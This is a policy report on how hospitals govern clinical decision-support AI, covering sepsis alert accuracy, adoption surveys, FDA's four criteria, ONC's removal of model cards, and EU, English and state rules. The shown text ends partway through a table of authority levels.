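# Governance of clinical decision-support AI in hospitals

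## What these tools are and who is involved in using them

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or urgency. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Newer tools use two broad types of artificial intelligence (AI). Predictive AI uses patterns in earlier patients' records to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Generative AI produces new text or images, and hospital tools that use it are mostly based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

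Governing these tools means deciding which ones to use, what each may do and who checks it, then finding out whether it works and stopping it if it does not. Most of the tools run inside or alongside the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds a hospital's notes, test results and orders. The company that supplies this system, the EHR vendor, often supplies AI tools as well. Epic is the market leader in the United States.

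### Kinds of tool

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to develop a particular problem. Common targets are deterioration on a ward and sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, runs the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model there and at three other health systems. In 2025, 70 per cent of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

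Emergency triage tools make a similar prediction when patients arrive. A nurse ranks new patients by urgency, and the software proposes a rank based on each patient's complaint, vital signs and history. For example, a tool might propose moving a 70-year-old with vague fatigue up two categories because of her pulse and an earlier admission, and the nurse would accept or reject the change. It is unclear how many hospitals use these tools, because the main national survey doesn't list triage as a separate use.

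Image prioritisation changes the order in which specialists read scans. Suppose a hospital's software detects a possible brain bleed on a scan at 3 a.m. and moves that scan from thirtieth to first in the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan. The danger is that a bleed the software misses will wait behind the scans it moved up. About 55 per cent of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025, a wider category than prioritisation. Richwine and colleagues found that 73 per cent of those hospitals got such tools only from sources other than their EHR vendor.

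Language-model assistants answer clinicians' questions, summarise charts and draft notes, messages or orders. Their most common form is ambient documentation, in which software records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In 2025, 73 per cent of hospitals used it, and 34 per cent used AI to draft discharge summaries. The newsletter iccn reports in *The deployment has already happened* that Banner Health gave 55,000 employees in 33 hospitals a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. An order is a human-confirmed action if an assistant drafts it and a clinician must approve it for that patient before it takes effect. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the leading models outscore most physicians on structured clinical tests, although nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated cases instead of real patients' data.

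Agents carry out several steps in a row. For example, a discharge agent might read the discharge plan, book the follow-up appointment, send the referral and chase a missing test result. If it does so within set bounds and no clinician approves the individual case, each step is a delegated action. Evidence from hospital practice is thin. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected agents to remove routine paperwork but add new work in checking results and handling exceptions. The paper describes most current healthcare AI as software that a human starts or supervises.

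### One sepsis alert, from data to outcome

In December 2022, nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began receiving alerts from COMPOSER, a sepsis model that researchers at the university had developed. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied how the alerts affected care.

When a patient arrives with a fever and a fast pulse, staff enter her vital signs and blood results in the EHR, which Epic supplies, and the COMPOSER software reads them in real time. It also compares her data with the cases its developers used to train it. If too few of those cases resemble hers for a reliable estimate, it labels her "indeterminate" instead of sending staff a doubtful alert.

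Epic's own sepsis model is a clear example of how a score becomes an alert. It recalculates a score between 0 and 100 for every patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more cases but interrupts staff more often.

Three measures describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it matters most to a nurse responding to an alert. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of their four health systems to give a sensitivity of 60 per cent. The threshold ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 30 would have triggered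 an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Specificity ranged from 83 to 96 per cent and PPV from 13 to 26 per cent.

An invented group of 1,000 patients, with rates close to Michigan's, shows how a specificity of 83 per cent can go with such a low PPV:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 797 | 813 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. Specificity is 797 out of 960, or 83 per cent. But PPV is 24 out of 187, about 13 per cent, because healthy patients so outnumber the septic ones that even a small error rate among them swamps the true alerts. In general:

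PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. If it halves to 2 per cent and the software stays the same, PPV drops to about 7 per cent. A vendor's PPV from one hospital therefore does not carry over to another.

The published figures also depend on which patients the researchers counted and how they counted predictions. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A ward manager might reasonably count those patients as missed, which would lower sensitivity from 60 to about 42 per cent. When the researchers treated every 15-minute score as a separate prediction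 about the next four hours, PPV fell to between 2 and 4 per cent.

In San Diego, the alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, and the nurse picks a response. Nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately in just over half of cases, and closed only about 6 per cent of alerts without answering. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, which may explain why they answered so many.

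A nurse who picks "No Infection Suspected" has made an override, a decision not to follow the tool's output. Many overrides are correct. In the invented group above, 163 of the 187 alerts concern patients without sepsis. But among patients who did have sepsis, Boussina and colleagues found that this override was associated with later treatment. For a typical 80-year-old man, their model estimated a wait from triage to antibiotics of 14.5 hours when the nurse chose that response and 7.7 hours when the nurse called the doctor. Part of this gap is probably due to differences between the patients, because nurses would tend to call about those who looked ill, and doctors would treat those patients sooner with or without an alert.

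The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to follow a wrong automated suggestion or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. A doctor makes the first kind of error by starting antibiotics on a false alert without examining the patient. Staff could make the second kind with the 16 unflagged patients in the table if they take the absence of an alert as reassurance. This second error is harder to notice because there is no alert to review afterward.

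In the five months after the tool's launch, 9.5 per cent of sepsis patients died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4 per cent would have died without it, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. This estimate calls for some caution because mortality before the launch had averaged 10.3 per cent, so more than half of the benefit depends on a statistical projection that deaths would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers also did not measure what happened to patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

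### Who stands behind the alert

In San Diego, the model developer and the hospital belonged to the same university, and the EHR vendor was a separate company. Epic is both the developer of the Epic Sepsis Model and the EHR vendor. Each hospital in the study by Wong and colleagues had the model fine-tuned (adjusted) on records of its own past patients, so each runs a version that exists nowhere else. A language-model assistant can also involve the company that trained the language model and the cloud provider whose computers run it.

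Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that when several parties build, adapt and configure one tool, it becomes hard to tell who is accountable, especially when harm comes from the way their contributions interact. Even if the model is correct, a patient can be harmed when the hospital sets the wrong threshold or the alert goes to someone who is off shift.

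*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that hospitals assign each tool a business owner who knows the clinical work it affects and a technology owner who knows the software, even when a vendor supplies it. A separate governance team oversees these owners. The clinician decides what to do about the tool's output. The patient bears the consequences but usually does not know the tool exists. Joyce and colleagues see this as a practical problem, because patients and families are often the first to notice harm and cannot report a fault in software they have never heard of.

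### How many hospitals use AI, and how many test it

The best national figures come from the information technology supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey. The association asks the person who knows most about each hospital's systems to complete the supplement. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs*. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) and MedTech Dive summarised that study. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covered 2024, and Richwine and colleagues covered 2025.

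| Survey year | Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Use generative AI | Test predictive AI on own patients' data (share of users) | Get models from EHR vendor (share of users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (McDill; MedTech Dive) | 2,425 | 65% inside the EHR | no figure | accuracy 61%, bias 44% | 79% |
| 2024 (Everson and colleagues) | 2,174 | 71% inside the EHR | 31.5% inside the EHR | accuracy 66%, bias 53% | 78% |
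| 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | 2,203 | 69% anywhere, 57% inside the EHR | 77% anywhere, 61% inside the EHR | no figure | predictive 74%, generative 61% |

The wording of the questions limits the comparisons between years. In 2025 the association asked whether a hospital currently used each type of AI, once for tools integrated into the EHR and once for tools outside it. The fair comparison for generative AI is therefore with current use in 2024, which nearly doubled from 31.5 per cent of hospitals to 61 per cent in 2025. Another 24.7 per cent had planned in 2024 to start within a year, so use grew more than hospitals had planned. Predictive AI inside the EHR seems to have fallen from 71 per cent, a figure that Richwine and colleagues take from a separate analysis of the 2024 survey, to 57 per cent. A real fall of that size is unlikely, and the new split between tools inside and outside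 the EHR may explain much of it. "Predictive AI" here also includes older statistical scores that involve no machine learning.

The association asked hospitals what share of their predictive models had been evaluated on the hospital's or health system's own data, for accuracy (such as sensitivity), for bias (such as different error rates across racial groups) and after launch. Everson and colleagues counted a hospital as doing a type of evaluation only if it did so for most or all of its models. By that standard, 47 per cent of hospitals that used predictive models did all three types in 2024 and 33 per cent did none. Of those that did none, 28 per cent were already using generative AI in their record system. MedTech Dive notes that hospitals that build their own models test more than those that buy them, and that respondents may have overstated how much they test.

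AHA (2025) asked the same questions about generative tools in its 2025 questionnaire, but Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers. The newest national figures on testing therefore date from 2024 and cover only predictive models. UPMC (2026), the Pittsburgh health system, reports that 92 per cent of respondents to a smaller 2026 survey evaluate outside AI tools before deployment. The sample was 27 health systems, according to HIT Consultant (2026), and their evaluations ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots. Only 44 per cent had a dedicated testing environment.

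Hospitals also use more suppliers than the table's vendor column indicates, because respondents could name several. Among hospitals using generative AI in 2025, 85 per cent had tools from third-party developers and 29 per cent had built or adapted their own. For predictive AI, the EHR vendor was still the most common source.

### The safeguard these tools rely on

Whatever the tool and whoever made it, the usual protection for the patient is that a clinician reviews the output before acting on it. Workload can weaken that review. San Diego's nurses each had fewer than two alerts a month to consider, but staff have far more to check on a ward where alerts arrive every shift and seven in eight are false. Yang and colleagues list overreliance and the growing work of checking outputs among the risks that may build up gradually.

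A hospital that buys a model depends on the supplier to explain how it works. Joyce and colleagues warn that frequent software updates can change the risks, and that some staff do not know AI is part of their workflow. If a hospital has never tested its sepsis model on its own patients, a nurse who opens a chart after an alert cannot tell whether such alerts are right one time in four or one time in eight.

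## Finding out which laws and regulators cover a tool

No single US regulator examines every tool a hospital might use, so the hospital has to classify each tool before it can tell who, if anyone, has checked it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, but much decision-support software does not meet that definition. A separate federal office has required the makers of certified record software to disclose how their predictive tools work, and that duty ends on 28 December 2026. A civil rights rule applies to the hospital itself, and some states add their own duties.

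FDA classifies each function of a product separately. One record system can contain a sepsis alarm, a chart summary and a readmission score, and FDA may regulate only one of them.

### The four FDA criteria

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Congress excluded administrative software, electronic patient records and software that only transfers or displays data. It also excluded decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

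1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about the patient or in general (such as clinical guidelines).
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
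4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a September 2022 version. Guidance does not bind anyone as a statute does, but vendors plan around it because it shows what FDA intends to enforce. Two FDA officials went through the new text in a public webinar, and their slides contain the most useful worked examples (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

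In criterion 1, FDA uses "pattern" to mean repeated measurements of the same thing, which covers more hospital software than a reader might expect. Vital signs that a nurse takes at separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern, but hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do, even when the software gets them from the record system rather than the monitor. FDA therefore treats a tool that uses those hourly readings to spot a deteriorating patient as a device. Ward staff often take vital signs about every four hours, which falls between the two examples, so it is unclear whether those readings form a pattern.

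For criterion 2, FDA asks whether the information is the kind clinicians would discuss with each other or with a patient, and whether well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. A blood pressure reading meets the criterion, but a genetic variant with no established link to the condition does not.

Software meets Criterion 3 if it gives the clinician a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, ranked or not. It fails if it gives a single specific diagnosis or instruction, because FDA regards that as directing the clinician rather than supporting a choice.

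Criterion 4 concerns the information a clinician can see and the time they have to review it. FDA recommends that the vendor state the tool's purpose and inputs, and describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm, on what data and with what results. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. FDA then considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It reasons that automation bias grows when a clinician has no time to weigh other information, so even a well-documented tool can fail the criterion if it is meant for emergencies.

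### What changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, FDA considered urgency under both criterion 3 and criterion 4. Faruq and Deoras explain that it now counts only under criterion 4. This change affects which tools can benefit from the main relaxation in the new guidance.

That relaxation concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Such software still fails criterion 3, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy it calls "enforcement discretion". A tool for urgent decisions cannot qualify because it fails criterion 4. If urgency still belonged to criterion 3, a vendor could argue that the relaxation covered emergency tools too.

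A vendor that relies on enforcement discretion is selling a device for which FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements. This is a weaker position than falling outside the legal definition of a device, because FDA can change its enforcement policy without an act of Congress. A hospital should ask the vendor whether it is relying on enforcement discretion or claiming that its tool is not a device.

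The phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate" is also very open to interpretation. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Two infectious disease specialists could easily disagree about whether only one drug is appropriate in such a case. The vendor makes that judgement first, so the hospital's pharmacists and physicians should see the reasoning before accepting that judgement.

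Software that analyses medical images or supports urgent decisions remains a device. Software that gives treatment advice directly to patients, such as an insulin calculator, also remains a device because criterion 3 covers only recommendations to professionals.

### Three tools classified

FDA's examples show how the criteria work together. The first two tools in this table use the same data: weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for strain on the heart.

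| Tool | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Meets | Meets | Fails: one specific output | Meets | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Meets | Meets | Fails: one specific output | Fails: urgent | FDA oversight |
| Detects sepsis from patient information and alerts a clinician | Meets | Meets | Fails: one specific output | Fails: urgent | FDA oversight |

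The first and second tools differ only in their time horizon. A doctor who sees a raised long-term risk can check the inputs, talk to the patient and decide at the next visit, but one who sees a high risk for the next 24 hours has to act and may have little besides the score to go on.

The boundary between those horizons is less clear. FDA would exercise discretion over software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant. But it treats software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from measurements such as daily heart rate and oxygen level as an urgent device. A 30-day readmission score falls between these examples, and FDA's treatment of it would probably depend on its inputs and intended use.

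The sepsis example appears to describe both the Epic Sepsis Model and San Diego's COMPOSER. A hospital that runs a sepsis alarm should therefore ask the supplier for either the FDA authorisation or a written explanation of why the supplier thinks the alarm does not need one. The alarm's presence in the record system is not evidence that FDA has reviewed it.

The same method gives a provisional answer for the other kinds of tool. Image prioritisation fails criterion 1. Software that ranks emergency arrivals probably fails criterion 4, because FDA treats an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient as failing it. A note-drafting tool that only writes down a consultation may fall under the separate exclusion for patient records, but if it also suggests a diagnosis, that function has to meet the four criteria.

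Language-model assistants are harder to classify. FDA would exercise discretion over software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest a single diagnosis, provided that the alternatives are highly improbable and a clinician reviews and finalises the output. But in a related example about radiology reports, software fails criterion 2 if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources. The vendor of a general chatbot trained on a large, mixed body of text would have more trouble showing where its information comes from than the vendor of an assistant that answers only from named guidelines.

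The exclusion is a poor fit for clinical actions delegated to software. If software changes a drug dose by itself, no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis. The discharge agent that books an appointment is different because booking is administrative.

If a tool is a device, the manufacturer generally needs FDA's authorisation before selling it, and the hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. But authorisation is limited evidence of benefit. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2 per cent of them.

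### Model cards and the end of the duty to supply them

The other federal check came through the certification programme for record software run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program. According to ASTP/ONC (2025), the office's name at the time, 96 per cent of hospitals had certified software in 2021.

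In January 2024 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule, which required certified software to come with model cards for its predictive tools from the start of 2025. A model card is a developer's disclosure of a model's purpose, training data, validation, limits and maintenance. The rule divided this disclosure into 31 items called source attributes. ONC defined a predictive tool as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis (Crowell & Moring, *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations*, 2024). That definition covers many tools that FDA does not regulate, including the long-term cardiovascular score.

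The items included who developed and funded the tool, its output, its intended use and any unsuitable uses. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool used particular demographic or social information about the patient. Other items covered known risks, outside validation, measured performance and maintenance plans. A children's hospital could learn from this information that a developer had trained its sepsis model only on adults. Developers also had to identify and reduce the tools' risks and keep that work up to date.

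The duty had a large gap from the beginning. It applied only to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Most hospitals with imaging AI get it from other suppliers, who often did not have to give them a model card.

ONC has now removed both duties in a rule called HTI-5. In December 2025 it proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC kept the basic privacy, security, usability and quality-management requirements after all, but completely removed the model-card and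 risk-management provisions.

GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027. A hospital that wants to keep the cards its record vendor now provides should save copies before 28 December, because the certification programme will then stop requiring vendors to publish them, though they may continue to do so.

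### ONC's reasons and the objections

ASTP/ONC's central argument is that the cards did not work. It wrote in the proposal that it had no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator opening one. It also knew of no hospital that had removed a bad algorithm, or tested one on its own data, because of a card. In HTI-1, ONC had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It concluded in the proposal that these benefits were not appearing.

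There is little evidence for this conclusion. In an April 2025 letter, when the duty was less than four months old, record vendors claimed that clinicians lack the time or background to use the cards, which the vendors themselves had to write. Vendors are also best placed to know who opens a card on their systems, and if nobody had to publish those figures, a lack of public evidence is unsurprising. The latest national figures on hospitals' testing predate the duty, so they cannot show whether the cards changed anything.

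Its argument about fairness is stronger. Certified record vendors had to disclose how their tools worked, while other companies selling similar tools to the same hospitals did not. ONC accepted that it lacked the authority to cover them all. This could be a reason to extend the duty through another law, but ONC could not do that itself.

The remaining reasons are about cost and policy. ONC cited vendors' complaints that the duties slowed innovation and a January 2025 executive order directing agencies to remove barriers to American AI development. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lighter certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. HHS estimates that the whole rule, not only its AI provisions, will save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the rule and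 said that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

A large majority of the public comments on model cards opposed their removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters argued that ONC had looked for the wrong readers, because the cards were mainly useful to the staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not to the clinicians who use it. This seems right, since a card can help those staff do their jobs even if few clinicians read it.

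The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal possible bias, for example by showing which patients the training data represented. AMIA, the professional association for medical informatics, supported the aim of reducing burdens in its comment *ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), but warned that removing transparency requirements could create unintended risks.

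ONC responded in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal non-discrimination rule. That division of work is reasonable for a sepsis alarm, but it leaves a gap for the long-term cardiovascular score, because FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements for that score and the non-discrimination rule does not test accuracy.

FDA's guidance gives hospitals some help in filling this gap. A vendor that says its software meets criterion 4 should be able to produce the plain-language account of data, methods and validation that FDA recommends. This account contains much of the same information as a model card, and the hospital can ask for it during procurement or require it in the contract.

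### What still binds a US hospital

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. An HHS rule under that section applies to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both paper flowcharts and machine-learning models. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. For each such tool, they must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

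In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the non-discrimination rule's gender-identity provisions but did not address the provision on decision-support tools. A year later ONC still relied on the rule as a reason for dropping model cards. Nonalgorithmic describes the rule as the only remaining federal minimum standard for tools that FDA does not review.

HTI-5 makes this duty harder to carry out. Model cards showed whether a tool used demographic inputs, which is the first thing the rule requires a hospital to find out. From 28 December, the hospital will have to get that information from each vendor itself. A sensible inventory would record the tool's name, its demographic inputs, who confirmed them and when, and what the hospital did about any risk. For instance, the hospital might replace a kidney-function formula that adjusts for race with one that does not. The rule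 covers only tools with demographic inputs, so this search could miss a model that never uses race but performs worse for Black patients. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model.

State laws deal mostly with review and disclosure. In Texas, SB 1188 has applied since September 2025 to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations. They must review the records the AI creates and tell patients they use it. A second Texas law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026 and requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the date of service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

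Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information to include a notice that AI produced them and instructions for reaching a human. Hospitals can omit the notice if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first. This exemption gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians review messages, but the law does not define how careful the review must be, so a doctor who approves 40 drafts in ten minutes may satisfy its wording without catching many errors.

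These laws differ enough that a health system working in several states needs a list of legal duties for each state. Each list should separate the duties of hospitals and clinicians from those of insurers, because several well-known state AI laws, including California's SB 1120, concern insurers' decisions about whether to approve care.

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a device in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the software before it is sold. European device law has no equivalent of the four US criteria, so the long-term cardiovascular score that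 FDA leaves alone would probably need an outside assessment in Europe.

A hospital that builds its own software can avoid part of this process if it uses the software only in-house. Among other conditions, it has to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. It also names emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. The duties for named uses, such as triage, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Amendments in 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, so a triage tool may come under the duties eight months before a sepsis alarm does.

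The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. A hospital that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant to the system's intended purpose.

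The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not specify how many alerts one person can oversee or how long a proper review takes, both of which a ward manager has to work out.

These requirements may change again before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforms to device law that would exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements.

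### England

England puts more of the formal safety work on the hospital. Two National Health Service standards cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use.

Under DCB0160, a hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The hospital keeps a log of hazards and prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the tool is acceptably safe for a stated use. It must review this work when the software or its use changes. A manufacturer's DCB0129 file helps but cannot replace the hospital's own, because the manufacturer does not know, for example, who will receive an alert overnight.

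For example, a hazard log might record that a sepsis alert could go to a nurse whose shift has ended, delaying antibiotics. The hospital's control is to send the alert to the nurse in charge if nobody responds within ten minutes, and its evidence is a test of this on each ward, including at night. The safety officer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. DCB0160 predates the current generation of AI and sets no minimum sensitivity or positive predictive value, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on the officer's judgement and time.

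The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the software as a device. Britain's device regulations still derive from older European rules, which put much decision-support software in class I, which lets the manufacturer declare compliance without an outside assessment. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. It took evidence until early February 2026, with recommendations planned for that year. Recommendations do not change a product's legal class, so a hospital should still check the device's current registration and ask what evidence supports it.

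### What each regime leaves to the hospital

None of these regimes covers whether a particular ward should use a particular tool. Liability law separately determines who pays if a patient is harmed.

| Regime | What it checks or requires | What it leaves to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, tool under oversight | The manufacturer's evidence for a stated use | Performance on its own patients, alert thresholds, staffing |
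| FDA, tool excluded or under enforcement discretion | Usually no FDA review before sale | Checking the vendor's legal claim and all of its evidence |
| ONC certification, until 28 December 2026 | Model cards and risk management for predictive tools supplied with certified software | Reading the cards and testing the tools |
| ONC certification, from 28 December 2026 | Neither of these | Obtaining the same information from vendors |
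| Section 1557 rule | Reasonable efforts to find tools with protected characteristics as inputs and reduce discrimination | Choosing the method, and testing accuracy |
| Texas and California laws | Review of AI-created records (Texas); disclosure to patients (both, with an exception in California for reviewed messages) | Making the review careful enough to catch errors |
| EU device law | Safety and performance for the intended purpose, with outside assessment from class IIa | Fit with local patients and workflow |
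| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent human oversight, monitoring, logs, suspension when a risk appears | Workload limits and the time each review needs |
| DCB0160 in England | A clinical safety officer, hazard log and safety case | Setting the level of acceptable risk and the performance standard |
| MHRA device rules | Compliance with device law, often on the manufacturer's own declaration for class I | Examining the evidence behind the declaration |

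## Deciding what a tool may do without a clinician's approval

Regulators mostly let each hospital decide where to use a tool and how far the tool may act there. The hospital should record that decision as an authorisation limit, which specifies what the tool may do, for which patients, and which actions need a clinician's approval. If nobody writes one, the vendor's default settings become the limit.

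### Who decides

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) recommends giving the decision to an AI committee with members from clinical leadership, informatics, quality and safety, legal or compliance, and the specialty that will use the tool. The committee would approve each tool for a particular workflow, decide what local testing it needs and oversee monitoring. The list doesn't mention bedside nurses, but nurses received San Diego's sepsis alerts, so a committee judging a similar tool should include a bedside nurse.

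A committee may meet only once a month, so someone has to be responsible for the tool between meetings. Joyce and colleagues call this person the business owner. For a clinical tool, the owner should be a named clinician with authority over the ward that uses it, because an informatics manager can change an alert's threshold but not how nurses respond to it.

AI tools enter a hospital when a department buys one, a vendor adds one in a software update, or a doctor opens a chatbot on a phone. Lubell, reporting for the American Medical Association on two panels of health-system leaders, describes a rise in "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the hospital's approval. An intake form should therefore cover new functions in existing software as well as new purchases. The form should record what the software will do, to which patients, who acts on the output, and what happens if the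 output is wrong. This information goes into an inventory with one line for each action the software can take.

Many health systems have not got this far. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93 per cent of the 27 systems in UPMC's survey used AI, but 63 per cent lacked an advanced AI strategy framework.

The committee also needs the power to refuse a tool, to approve less than the applicant asked for, and to withdraw approval later. It should make its initial decision before the hospital signs a contract, because once the hospital has paid for a three-year licence, the committee will be under pressure to find a use for the tool.

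### What the Joint Commission certifies

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body that develops good practice. According to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), the guidance covers quality monitoring, data security, patient privacy and transparency, and reporting of risks, adverse events and bias.

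In June 2026, CHAI released governance playbooks developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their eight subjects: AI policy, organisational structure, resources, management of each tool over its lifetime, risk and impact assessment, data, third parties, and training and feedback. The playbooks set baseline controls, which each hospital interprets for its own circumstances.

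A week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. It assesses hospitals and health systems in five areas: governance; data management; reduction of risk and bias; monitoring and validation of safety and performance; and transparency, education and training. Reviewers may check, for example, whether a hospital has a written policy on permitted and prohibited uses of AI.

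Under this programme, the Joint Commission certifies hospitals, not AI products. A certificate is evidence that a hospital has a process for testing its sepsis alarm, but it does not show how often the alarm is right. The committee still has to decide which actions to delegate. The programme is six months old, too new for anyone to know whether patients fare better in certified hospitals.

### Five levels of authority

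*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of what software may do. The examples in this table are invented and follow one patient with a low potassium level.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the latest potassium result and the trend |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a potassium supplement |
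| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order, which a doctor must sign |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Places the order itself if the patient meets preset conditions |
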